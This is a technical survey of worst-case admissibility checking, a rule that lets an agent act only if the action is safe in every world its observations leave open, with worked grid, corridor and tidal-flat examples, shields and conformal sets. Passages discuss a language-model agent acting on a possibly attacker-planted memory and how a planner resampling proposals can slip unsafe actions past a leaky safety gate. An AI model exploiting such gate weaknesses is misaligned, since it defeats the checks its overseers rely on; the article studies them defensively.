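# Worst-case admissibility checking: allowing an action only if it is safe in every world the agent's observations leave possible

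## What the check demands

Worst-case admissibility checking is a safety rule for agents that cannot see their whole situation. An agent here is anything that picks actions, such as a robot, a road vehicle, a planning program, or a language model that can send email or delete files. The rule allows an action only if it is safe in every state that the agent's observations leave possible. If the action does harm in even one of those states, the rule blocks it, however improbable that state is. Control engineers developed the idea in the late 1960s for machines under unknown disturbances. Planning and logic have their own versions, and in 2026 several papers applied the rule to language-model agents that use tools. Its main drawback is conservatism, meaning that it also blocks actions that would have done no harm.

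### Pits and breezes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence contains a small example that shows the rule at work. It comes from a game, the "wumpus world", which Genesereth introduced according to *Some Questions*, a course page from Temple University. An agent explores a cave of sixteen squares, four by four, some of which hold pits. Molloy (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the rules that matter: a pit causes a breeze in every adjacent square, and each square other than the starting square (1,1) holds a pit with probability 0.2. (The cave also houses a monster, the wumpus, which plays no part here.)

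The agent has visited (1,1), where it felt nothing, and the neighbouring squares (1,2) and (2,1), where it felt a breeze. It can now go on to three new squares. (1,3) lies beyond (1,2), (3,1) lies beyond (2,1), and (2,2) touches both. The breeze at (1,2) means there is a pit in (1,3) or (2,2), or in both. The breeze at (2,1) means there is a pit in (2,2) or (3,1), or in both. Each of the three new squares may or may not have a pit, so there are eight possible layouts, and five of them fit what the agent felt. The other three, which have no pits, a pit only in (1,3), or a pit only in (3,1), would leave at least one breeze unexplained.

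| Layout | Pits in | New squares safe to enter | Chance if pits have probability 0.2 | Chance if 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (2,2) | (1,3), (3,1) | 55.2% | 97.05% |
| w₂ | (1,3), (2,2) | (3,1) | 13.8% | 0.98% |
| w₃ | (2,2), (3,1) | (1,3) | 13.8% | 0.98% |
| w₄ | (1,3), (3,1) | (2,2) | 13.8% | 0.98% |
| w₅ | all three | none | 3.4% | 0.01% |

Each row is a possible world, a complete state of affairs that the observations have not ruled out. Square (1,3) has a pit in w₂, w₄ and w₅, square (3,1) in w₃, w₄ and w₅, and square (2,2) in every world except w₄. The check forbids entering any of these squares because each has a pit in at least one world. *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020), a course handout, describes the agent as "stuck", with no safe place to explore. The agent can still walk back over the squares it has visited.

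A pit is much more likely in (2,2) than in (1,3) or (3,1). A layout's weight is the product of 0.2 for each pit and 0.8 for each square without one. This gives 0.128 for w₁, 0.032 each for w₂, w₃ and w₄, and 0.008 for w₅, for a total of 0.232. The layouts with a pit in (1,3) weigh 0.072 together, so the risk there is 0.072/0.232, or about 31%, and by symmetry the risk in (3,1) is the same. The layouts with a pit in (2,2) weigh 0.2 together, so the risk there is 0.2/0.232, or about 86%.

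If the probability of a pit is 0.01 instead of 0.2, a single pit in the middle becomes by far the most likely explanation of both breezes. The risk rises to about 99% in the middle and falls to about 2% at each side, but the check still forbids all three squares. For a general pit probability p, the risk at each side is p(2 − p)/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is roughly 2p when p is small and reaches zero only if pits are impossible.

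An observation can change the verdict by removing worlds. Suppose a remote sensor reports no breeze at (1,4), on the far side of (1,3). Then (1,3) has no pit, which leaves only w₁ and w₃. The agent may enter (1,3) because it is safe in both. The agent also now knows that (2,2) has a pit, but not whether (3,1) does. If the sensor had reported a breeze instead, all five layouts would remain possible, because a pit in (2,4) could have caused it.

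### The rule and its proof

The possible-world set W contains every world that the agent's observations leave possible when it chooses an action. The safety map Γ (gamma) assigns to each world w the set Γ(w) of actions that are safe in it. An action a is admissible when a ∈ Γ(w) for every w in W, so the set of admissible actions is the intersection of all the sets Γ(w). If the actions are the three moves into new squares, the intersection for the grid is empty, because Γ(w₁) and Γ(w₄) have no move in common and Γ(w₅) is itself empty.

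*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses the same definition for language-model agents that act on stored memories. In its example, a user asks the agent to remove temporary files and send a note when done. The agent's memory supplies a directory and a recipient. In one possible world, both memories are correct. In another, somebody has since put shared results in that directory, so deletion would destroy them. In a third, the record of the recipient is out of date or was planted by an attacker. Deletion is unsafe in the second world and sending is unsafe in the third, so neither is admissible. An agent that considered only one interpretation of its memory might well do both.

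If the true world w* is in W, every admissible action is safe. An admissible action a is in Γ(w) for every w in W, so it is also in Γ(w*), the set of actions that are safe in the true world.

The difficulty lies in meeting the check's two premises, that W contains the true world and that Γ is right about which actions are safe there. Akewar and Ranjan show that if W contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α, an unsafe action is allowed with probability at most α, because that can happen only when the true world lies outside W. If W is empty, the definition makes every action admissible, since no world remains in which an action could be unsafe. An implementation must therefore treat an empty W as a sign of a faulty model or sensor and refuse every action.

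Ruling out worlds can only add admissible actions, because an action that is safe throughout W is also safe throughout any subset W′. It may add none. If the agent learns that (1,3) holds a pit, w₂, w₄ and w₅ remain possible, and no new actions become admissible. The result applies to a fixed moment and a fixed safety map, since W can grow again as the world changes. Omitting a possible world from W is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one, because an omission can void the safety guarantee, while an extra world can only restrict the agent's choice of actions.

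No test based on the same breezes would let the agent explore without risk. In w₁ only the two side squares are safe, and in w₄ only the middle one is, but the agent feels the same thing in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general form of this limit, ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1, for gates that approve or reject an agent's proposals. Here ᾱ bounds the probability that the gate certifies something unsafe, 1 − β is the usefulness the designer requires of the gate, and δ bounds how well the observations separate two states that need different safe decisions. If the observations do not separate them at all, δ is 0, and a gate with ᾱ = 5% can reach a usefulness of at most 5%. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, similarly show, without using probabilities, that a sound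 guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases only if worlds that look alike call for the same decision. The designer can improve the agent's observations or settle for actions that are safe in all the look-alike states.

### Expected value and minimax

Decision theory offers two better-known ways of choosing when the state is uncertain. An agent maximising expected value weights each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the best average. An agent using minimax ignores probabilities and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, compares the two methods for a robot with three actions and three possible states of nature. Under minimax, the robot takes the first action, whose loss never exceeds 1. If the states have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action has the lowest expected loss, −1. If the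 probabilities are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose that an agent on the grid loses 1,000 points if it falls and none if it walks back. When pits have probability 0.2, an agent that maximises expected value will step into a side square if a safe new square is worth more than 450 points. When pits have probability 0.01, that threshold drops to about 20 points. A minimax agent walks back in both cases, because it might lose the full 1,000 points on any new square. So far, minimax and the worst-case check give the same result.

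Minimax and the check give different results when no safe option exists. Suppose a flood closes the way back, and any pit in (2,2) is shallow, so falling in loses the agent 10 points instead of 1,000. Minimax now sends the agent into (2,2), where it will fall with a probability of 86% or 99%. If a shallow fall still counts as harm, the check allows no action. Minimax always returns an action if the number of options is finite, but the check needs a fallback from the designer, such as waiting or calling a person, for cases where it allows none.

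Worst-case admissibility checking is formally close to minimax optimization. If every safe outcome has a loss of 0 and every unsafe one a loss of 1, an action is admissible exactly when its worst-case loss is 0. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, used this approach to express the problem of steering a system into a target region as a minimax problem.

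The check does not rank the actions that pass, so the agent needs a second criterion to choose among them, which can be expected value. Akewar and Ranjan's controller takes the certified action with the highest task reward, less a penalty for severe side effects. In *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates*, Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026) rank only the choices that pass, by worst-case cost, and prove that a different order of steps gives a different theory. The order also matters in practice, because an agent that picks its favourite action before running the check may be left with no action even though a decent admissible one was available.

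### When to leave probabilities out

The simplest reason to ignore probabilities is that the agent has none it can trust. On the grid, the risk at the side is 31% or 2%, depending on a number the agent cannot check. LaValle advises using probabilities when they rest on valid statistics and considering the worst case when they do not, and he warns against calling all states equally likely just because data are lacking. Bertsekas and Rhodes favour their approach when a system must meet its tolerances with certainty, or when the uncertainty is easier to describe as a set than with probabilities, as it may be. They mention chemical processes that must stay out of a critical region, and spacecraft re-entry. Past frequencies are also a weak guide when an opponent picks the bad case on purpose, as with the planted recipient.

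A less obvious reason to require safety in every possible world is that a planner may keep proposing actions until one passes. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly passes an unsafe one 5% of the time. If all the proposals are unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty, even if the planner has no ill intent. With the worst-case check, if W, the set of worlds the observations leave possible, contains the true world, then every admissible action is safe, whichever one the planner picks and however often it proposes. The remaining statistical risk is in constructing W, which might leave out the true world.

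The rule is a poor choice where losses are small, the statistics are reliable and the same decision comes up many times. The average outcome matters most in those cases, and refusing to accept a 2% risk of a minor loss will do more harm than the loss would. The rule also does badly when the set of possible worlds is so broad that every useful action fails in at least one of them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* uses reversibility to decide when the rule should apply.

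In the scheme this 2026 paper describes, an irreversible action starts only when physical measurements have confirmed all its preconditions. A reversible action taken on a false assumption leaves the physical state intact and wastes a bounded amount of time. A less strict check keeps the probabilities of the possible worlds and allows an action once it is safe with probability at least θ, but it no longer guarantees safety.

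### Where the rule comes from

Hans Witsenhausen of Bell Telephone Laboratories published two of the founding papers in 1968. In February, *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* considered a system under a bounded but otherwise unknown disturbance. It defined the "guaranteed performance" of a control law as its highest cost over all disturbances, and sought the law that minimizes this cost. In October, *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* described the set of all states compatible with the observations so far, which is the counterpart of W. The controller computes this set step by step from the previous set and the newest observation. Witsenhausen noted that the set has the same role as the posterior distribution in probabilistic estimation.

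Bertsekas and Rhodes then asked how to keep a system inside a prescribed region at every moment (a "target tube") when the controller knows only which sets the disturbances lie in. They treat each disturbance as chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. They work backwards from the final time, keeping at each step only the states from which some control leads into the next region whatever the disturbance. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for a controller that measures the state exactly, but only sufficient conditions for one with noisy measurements, which is the case closest to the grid.

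Planning research has a similar requirement. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions, with no sensing along the way, that reaches the goal from every possible initial situation. This is stricter than the check, because the plan has to succeed in every world as well as do no harm. *Planning with Incomplete Information*, by Kakas, Miller and Toni, gives an example of such a plan in a model without side effects. One injection protects patients with blood type O, another protects everyone else, and a planner that does not know the patient's type orders both. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, by Tu, Son and Baral (2006), describes a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is shut but not whether it is locked, and flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked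 one. No fixed sequence works from both starting points, though the problem is trivial if the robot can first check the lock.

The same test appears in logic as entailment. A body of knowledge entails a statement if the statement is true in every world where that knowledge holds. Chiarandini's *Lecture 4 Uncertainty*, based on Russell and Norvig's slides, describes agents that store what they learn as sentences in a knowledge base and query it to decide what to do. The answers should follow from the stored sentences. An agent that enters a square only if its knowledge entails "there is no pit here" is running the worst-case check.

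### "Admissible" in game theory

Game theorists use "admissible" differently. They call a strategy admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it, meaning no other does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and strictly better against something. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, apply this definition to robots that share a workspace with people. Their robot has to move a box that a person can always snatch away, so no strategy guarantees success. But an admissible strategy always exists, so the robot can still make its best attempt.

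The grid shows how much the two meanings of "admissible" differ. In game-theoretic terms, the layout of the pits is the opponent's move. If reaching a safe new square has some value, stepping into (1,3) beats walking back in w₁ and w₃, stepping into (3,1) beats it in w₁ and w₂, and stepping into (2,2) beats it in w₄. Walking back beats all three in w₅. Each step into a new square also beats each of the other two in at least one layout. No option dominates another, so all four are admissible in the game-theoretic sense, even stepping into (2,2), which has an 86% probability of holding a pit. The worst-case check admits only walking back.

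## Building the set of possible worlds and keeping it current

The agent has to update W, the set of possible worlds, each time it acts. It first collects every world the action could lead to from any world in W, then deletes those that contradict what it observes next.

For a model with finitely many states, one line covers both steps. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new set is

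W′ = { w′ : P(w′, o | w, a) > 0 for at least one w in W },

where P(w′, o | w, a) is the probability that a leads from w to w′ and produces o. *Revelations* (2024) gives this formula for a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the standard model of an agent that sees its surroundings only through imperfect signals. The result depends only on which probabilities are above zero, so a transition counts the same at 0.9 as at 0.0001. In this setting W goes by the name of belief support, because it is the set of states with non-zero probability.

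Tuan, Baral and Son, in *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information*, give the example of a prince facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and a princess behind the other. W contains two worlds, and opening either door is fatal in one of them. The prince can use smell to detect where the tiger is. This changes nothing behind the doors, but it removes one world from W and makes the princess's door admissible. A planner working in advance does not know what the prince will smell, so it needs a separate set of worlds for each possible result. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to build such sets by taking all the states that could follow from any state in the current set and grouping them by the observation they would produce.

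Continuous quantities work the same way. Suppose a robot knows it is between 4 and 6 metres along a corridor, and it moves forward 1 metre, give or take 0.2. Its new position is between 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 and 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 metres. A range finder with an error of at most 0.5 metres now reads 6.5, so the position must also be between 6 and 7 metres. The robot keeps the overlap of the two intervals, which is [6, 7].

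Here the sensor alone would have given the same answer. With a reading of 7, the sensor would allow [6.5, 7.5] and the overlap would be [6.5, 7.2], which is narrower than either interval. With a reading of 8, the two intervals would not overlap, so W would be empty, which would show that at least one of the robot's error bounds was wrong.

Control engineers call this method set-membership estimation. *Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2021) uses it for road vehicles and intersects the predicted set with a separate measurement set from each sensor.

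W must grow again whenever something may have changed unseen. If the range finder fails after the reading of 6.5, each further move widens the robot's interval by 0.4 metres, and after five moves [6, 7] has become [10, 13]. Standing still stops that growth, but other things can keep moving. If the robot last saw a person 10 metres away, and people there walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, then four seconds later the person may be anywhere from 4 to 16 metres away. Likewise, if a language-model agent listed the files in a shared directory an hour ago, W must again include worlds in which the directory holds new files, unless nobody else can write to it.

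### Sets that are larger than necessary

The exact set of possible worlds is often too big to store. On the four-by-four grid of pits and breezes, the agent has visited three squares. The other thirteen could hold pits in 8,192 combinations, of which 5,120 are consistent with the two breezes. A more compact method marks each fact as true, false or undecided, so it stores thirteen entries instead of 5,120 layouts.

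Tu and colleagues built their planner on a record of this kind, which keeps only the facts that are true in every possible world. The statement "A or B" is true if either entry is true, false if both are false, and undecided otherwise. The record therefore cannot store "there is a pit in (1,3) or in (2,2)". Both squares are undecided, and all 8,192 combinations remain possible, including those in which a breezy square has no pit next to it. The record is an over-approximation, a larger, simpler set that contains the exact set of possible worlds.

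This can block safe actions. Suppose the agent learns that the cave has exactly one pit. Only a pit in (2,2) explains both breezes, so a check against the exact set allows the agent to enter (1,3) and (3,1). In the record, the pit could be in any unvisited square, so the check still forbids all three new squares. The agent could work through the combinations of pits that explain the breezes again, but the record is meant to avoid that work.

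The record also misses conclusions that require reasoning by cases. Of the two injections mentioned earlier, one protects patients with blood type O and the other protects everyone else, so a patient who receives both is protected in every possible world. But if the record applies an effect only when its condition is known to hold, "protected" stays undecided because the patient's blood type is unknown.

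In return, planning becomes easier. Tu and colleagues show that conditional planning with their record is NP-complete, so a computer can verify a proposed plan quickly. With the exact set, planning belongs to Σ₂P, a class that computer scientists believe is harder, and even verifying a plan may require searching many worlds. They also prove that the record is sound, meaning that whatever it marks as true is true in every possible world. They found that the conclusions it misses were not really a problem on the benchmarks in the literature.

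In some domains, the record loses no information. Tuan and colleagues keep two lists, one of facts known to be true and one of facts known to be false. Ordinary actions move facts between the lists in fixed ways, and a sensing action produces a new pair of lists for each possible result. In their domains, the agent starts from a list of separate facts, and each action has the same effects wherever the agent can take it, so updating the lists gives the same result as updating the exact set of possible worlds.

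For continuous quantities, the simple shape is often a zonotope, a symmetrical convex body stored as a centre and some directions. The overlap of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so after each observation the estimator must enclose the overlap in a new one. According to *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019), the sets may become quite conservative after many updates. The paper's constrained zonotopes represent the overlap exactly, but each update makes them more complex, and simplifying them enlarges them again.

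An agent that keeps probabilities can also over-approximate. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) consider a sensor whose error rates are known only within ranges, so many probability estimates fit the same observations. The number of corners in the exact set of estimates can grow exponentially over time, so they store a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability.

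In one worked example, there are only two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then makes an observation whose probability is 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.24), or about 0.54, and the highest is about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes if the acceptance threshold θ is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.6. Looser bounds could only lower the 0.54, so they might block the action but could never allow one that the exact bounds would reject.

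### Sets that leave worlds out

Over-approximating the set of possible worlds keeps the guarantee even if the check looks beyond the next action. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) calls a set of possible worlds winning if a single policy succeeds whichever world in the set is the true one, and proves that every subset of a winning set is also winning. An agent that verifies that the larger set is winning therefore knows that the exact set inside it is too.

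Under-approximation, which replaces W with a smaller set, lacks this protection because the smaller set may leave out the true world. This can happen when an agent keeps only the likely worlds. On the grid, an agent that kept only the most likely layout would admit stepping into (1,3), where the risk of a pit is 31%.

Random sampling can also leave out worlds in which an action is unsafe, though less obviously. Suppose pits have probability 0.01, so the risk of a pit in (1,3) is about 2%, and the agent represents W by 100 layouts sampled according to their probabilities. There is a 14% chance that none of the 100 has a pit in (1,3), in which case the check admits the step.

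Sampling is still attractive because it is fast. Scarbro and Mangal tested both approaches on four benchmarks. Their sound method was practical on the smaller models but did not scale to the largest. A sampling-based variant scaled further, but they give no comparable guarantee for it.

### What the agent must know beforehand

The robot in the corridor relied on two error bounds, which have to cover the worst error that can occur, not just the typical error. If wheel slip can make a move cover 1.5 metres, a robot that starts at 6 metres can end at 7.5, which is outside the predicted interval, so W would not contain its true position.

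*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows what a finite model must contain to support a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions before an agent learning by trial and error chooses. The shield tracks W with the update above, so the model must include which transitions are possible but doesn't need their probabilities.

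The shield's model must include every transition that occurs in reality. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of bad states, the model may also include transitions that never occur, because they add worlds to W, and extra worlds can only block more actions. The model must also be right about which observations each state can produce, since a mistake there could remove the true world from W.

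A shield that must also ensure that the agent can reach a goal needs the exact set of transitions. Suppose the model gives a jammed door a small chance of opening at each push, but the real door never opens. In the model, a plan to keep pushing is certain to succeed eventually, but in reality the agent stays safe without ever reaching its goal. Carr and colleagues add that a shield with the same hard guarantees is generally impossible to build from a still looser model, such as one that omits real transitions.

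### When the rules are unknown too

An agent may not know what its actions do. If it has a finite list of candidate models, it can treat the correct model as another hidden fact, so that each possible world is a pair of a state and a model. Bovy, Probine and colleagues formalise this construction in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025). Their motivating example is the conservation of an endangered bird, where experts disagree about the dynamics and nobody wants to favour one expert over another. They use the construction to maximise worst-case reward, but a worst-case safety check can use the same pairs.

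The model in each pair never changes, so the agent can learn by ruling models out. Suppose a lever opens a valve under one model and closes it under the other. If the agent pulls the lever when the valve is half open and observes the result, it can delete every pair that contains the wrong model. If it instead allowed for a different model at every step, it could never rule one out.

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, consider an agent with no such list. It has only records of earlier plans that worked, showing the actions and some of the facts before and after each one. From these it has to learn each action's effects and preconditions (the facts that must hold for the action to work). They call a learned model safe if it never allows an action that would be impossible in reality, and if every plan that reaches a goal in the model also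 reaches it in reality.

The first algorithm, PI-SAM, begins by assuming that no action has any effect and that every action requires every fact to be both true and false, which no state can satisfy. It then relaxes these assumptions as the data permit. If a record shows that a robot picked up a crate while the light was off, PI-SAM drops the precondition that the light must be on to pick up a crate. If a fact was false before an action and true afterwards, PI-SAM adds it to the action's effects.

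PI-SAM uses a fact only if the record shows it both before and after the action. Without this rule, if the record showed that the light was off before a crate was lifted but didn't show the light afterwards, PI-SAM could drop the precondition that the light be on and miss that lifting the crate switches it on. A plan that required the light to stay off would then fail.

PI-SAM's model is safe however few records it has, and more data only make it more useful. The number of records needed for a useful model is at most

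m = (1/(εη)) · (2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ)),

where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of facts. With that many records, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the model fails on no more than a share ε of new problems from the same source. The number η is a lower bound on the chance that a record shows a fact on both sides of an action in the cases where PI-SAM could learn from it. With 5 actions, 20 facts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,230 records are enough if every fact is visible. If each value is visible with probability 0.3, η falls to 0.09 and the number rises to about 24,700. If some fact is never visible, no safe model can allow any action at all, because each action might require that fact or its opposite.

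Le and colleagues tested PI-SAM on ten standard planning domains. Every action its learned preconditions allowed was possible in reality, and they allowed between 80% and 100% of the possible actions. FAMA, an established algorithm without a safety guarantee, allowed impossible actions in most of the domains. In its worst case, a transport problem, only 77% of the actions it allowed were possible. Missing information slowed PI-SAM's learning about as much as the formula predicts. In the puzzle game Sokoban, learning the correct preconditions took 6 observed transitions with full visibility, 55 when each value was visible with probability 0.3, and 563 when the probability was 0.1.

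PI-SAM discards some information, much as the true/false/undecided record does. If a fact was false before two consecutive actions and true after them, and its value in between was not recorded, at least one of the two actions made it true. PI-SAM cannot represent this. The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, stores it as a constraint and looks for a plan that works under every set of effects the constraints allow. Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve a problem that EPI-SAM cannot, because if a plan fails under even one model that fits the data, that model might be the real one. In the experiments, a simplified version of EPI-SAM allowed at most three percentage points more of the possible actions than PI-SAM did, so PI-SAM lost little while taking less computation.

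All of this assumes that actions always have the same effects and that the records are correct. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) instead learns a probability for each possible effect. An agent can plan with such a model, but the strict check must still include improbable effects because they are possible.

### Sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability

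A neural network that interprets camera images might give any answer in any state, so strictly speaking, none of its answers rules out any state. Scarbro and Mangal found that this can make a shield like that of Carr and colleagues, which ignores how probable each error is, too conservative to use. The designer can instead accept a set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and conformal prediction is a common way to build one.

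The method needs calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that were not used to train the network. Each case gets a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct state. The designer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 2,000 cases and α = 0.05, that is 2,001 × 0.95 = 1,900.95, so the cut-off is the 1,901st smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

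The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 2,000 calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that all 2,001 could have come in any order with equal probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 2,001, so it falls within the first 1,901 with a probability of 1,901/2,001, or just over 95%.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with the worst-case check for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. In the experiments, a small simulated wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft. Its position and heading were divided into 15 states, and the shield allowed an action only if it was acceptable in every state in the set. With 95% sets, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. With 99% and 99.5% sets, which were larger,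 the shield was very likely to block every action at some point, and the robot completed its run less often than with the simpler shield.

The 95% applies to each image separately, and a run uses many images. If misses are independent, the chance that twenty sets all contain the truth is 36%. A miss is worse when the agent carries the sets forward through the update cycle, because later observations cannot restore the true world once the agent has deleted it. To keep the total risk over 100 images at 5%, the designer can set α to 0.0005 for each. With 2,000 calibration cases, the cut-off is then the largest score, and a smaller α would need more cases.

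The 95% is also an average over all kinds of images. If 5% of them show fog, the sets could miss the truth in every foggy image and still meet the guarantee.

The agent's own behaviour can also undermine the assumption. Scarbro and colleagues point out that their calibration data come from an agent without the shield. Once the shield restricts its actions, the agent visits different positions, and the new images no longer resemble those used for calibration. They suggest collecting fresh data with the shield running and calibrating again, but they defer the proof that this works.

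Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits a state, so they still hold when the agent's behaviour changes. However, they can change with the camera and the weather, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true rates move outside the estimated ranges.

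## Testing an action now and for what follows

The simplest version of the check looks one step ahead and blocks any action that could cause immediate harm in some possible world. An agent that relies on it can end up in a position where no available action is safe.

### A harmless wait

Suppose a robot crossing a tidal flat reaches two paths to the far shore, only one of which will stay above water. The safe path is the left one in state s₁ and the right one in state s₂, but the robot cannot tell the two states apart. It can take either path, go back to the home shore, or wait. If it waits, the tide cuts off the way back, so s₁ becomes t₁ and s₂ becomes t₂. The robot cannot tell t₁ and t₂ apart either, and it survives only by going left in t₁ and only by going right in t₂.

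At {s₁, s₂} the one-step check blocks both paths, because each is fatal in one of the worlds. It allows going back, and also waiting, which does no immediate harm in either world. If the robot waits, its set of possible worlds becomes {t₁, t₂}. Going left is then fatal in t₂, going right in t₁, and standing still in both, so no action is admissible.

Looking further ahead in each world separately does not help. In s₁ the robot could wait and then go left, and in s₂ it could wait and then go right. "Wait" would therefore stay in the safety map for both states, even if the map listed only actions after which the robot can still survive. But the robot doesn't know which state it is in, so it can't tell which plan to follow.

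The error lies in the order of two quantifiers:

- For every world w in W, there is an action a with a ∈ Γ(w).
- There is an action a such that a ∈ Γ(w) for every world w in W.

Only the first statement is true of {t₁, t₂}. An agent that sees the whole state needs only the first to hold, because it can pick the action that suits the state, but an agent that cannot tell the worlds apart needs the second.

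The same distinction applies to policies, which are rules for choosing actions from what the agent has observed. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* proves that if two possible-world sets each have a winning policy, a single policy can win from either set, because the agent knows which set it has. Policies for two single states may not combine into one that wins when the agent can't tell the states apart. Here {t₁} and {t₂} are both winning sets, but their union is not.

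### Deleting sets with no safe continuation

The fix is to test sets of possible worlds instead of single worlds. A set is winning if some way of acting avoids harm forever, whichever of its worlds is the actual one. An action passes if every set it could lead to is winning. The following algorithm finds all the winning sets.

1. List every possible-world set that contains no harmful state.
2. For each set on the list, look for an action after which every possible next set is also on the list. There is one next set for each observation the agent might make. If no such action exists, mark the set, and delete all marked sets at the end of the pass.
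3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

On the tidal flat, the list starts with eight sets: {s₁}, {s₂}, {s₁, s₂}, {t₁}, {t₂}, {t₁, t₂}, {home} and {far}. Once the robot reaches either shore, it can stay there. The first pass deletes {t₁, t₂} because every action there might drown the robot. In the second pass, waiting at {s₁, s₂} no longer qualifies because it leads to a deleted set, but {s₁, s₂} stays on the list because going back leads to {home}. This pass deletes nothing, leaving seven winning sets. At {s₁, s₂}, the repaired check blocks waiting and allows only going back. If the robot knew it was in s₁, it could also wait or go left.

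An agent that starts in a set on the final list always has an action that keeps it on the list, so it can always avoid harm. The algorithm deletes a set in the first pass only if every action from it might do harm immediately, and in a later pass only if every action might lead to harm or to a set deleted in an earlier pass. So if the algorithm deletes a set in pass k, an unlucky combination of world and observations can bring an agent that starts there to harm within k moves, whatever the agent does.

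### Planning for future observations

Now suppose the robot will be able to see from the rising water which path is still dry. It can then tell t₁ from t₂, so waiting leads to either {t₁} or {t₂}. Both are winning sets, so the algorithm allows waiting. A check that ignores future observations would put both outcomes into the set {t₁, t₂} and block a safe action.

According to *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), most safety methods for robots that interact with people make this second error. These methods assume that the robot will learn nothing new during the period they analyse. The paper's main example is a car approaching somebody crossing the road. The car does not know whether the person is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 metres per second in one direction.

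The encounter is modeled as a game whose state includes both the physical positions and the car's current belief about the person's type. The car chooses the action with the best worst case, taking into account how its belief will change as it watches the person move. The person may behave ambiguously to hide their type, and the car may steer to make them reveal it. The main assumption is that the person never does something that only an improbable type could do. In the experiments, "improbable" meant a probability below 0.2 under the car's belief.

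Hu and colleagues could solve a simplified version of the game accurately on a grid. They compared four policies in 1,000 random encounters, then repeated the test with people who broke the assumption by acting like types whose probability was as low as 0.05.

| Policy | Types it guards against | Failures | Mean time to finish | Failures when the assumption is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Only the most probable | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
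| Contingency | Those now above the cut-off | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Robust | All, at all times | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | Those above the cut-off, now and as the belief changes | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

The robust policy is the closest to a worst-case check that ignores future observations, and it took a third longer than the Deception Game policy. That difference does not measure the value of foresight alone, because the Deception Game policy also drops types whose probability falls below a cut-off. The contingency policy used the same cut-off but did not plan for changes in belief, which probably explains its failures. With a cut-off of zero, the Deception Game policy would guard against every type. On the tidal flat, by contrast, seeing the dry path rules out one of the worlds completely, so waiting is safe without any cut-off.

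A more realistic version, with nine possible destinations for the person, was too large to solve exactly. Hu and colleagues instead approximated the policies with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), which lost the guarantee. Against an adversary who kept to the assumption, the Deception Game policy failed in 5.7% of runs and the robust policy in 22.3%. Counting both failures and timeouts, the robust policy left 84.6% of runs unfinished. When the adversary broke the assumption, the Deception Game policy failed in 36.4% of runs and the robust policy in 8.1%. The Deception Game policy, though faster, is therefore a poor choice if the car's inferences about people are unreliable.

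### Staying safe and reaching a goal

An agent can avoid harm without getting its job done. On the tidal flat, if the robot cannot tell from the water which path is dry, it can go home and stay there forever without breaking any rule.

A shield that only has to avoid harm can leave the agent stuck with every action blocked, as Carr and colleagues warn. Their definition requires every action the shield allows to lead to winning sets, so a shield that allows no actions satisfies it trivially. The deletion algorithm leaves every set on its list with at least one acceptable action, so the agent cannot get stuck if the shield allows all the acceptable actions, though it may still circle in a harmless dead end.

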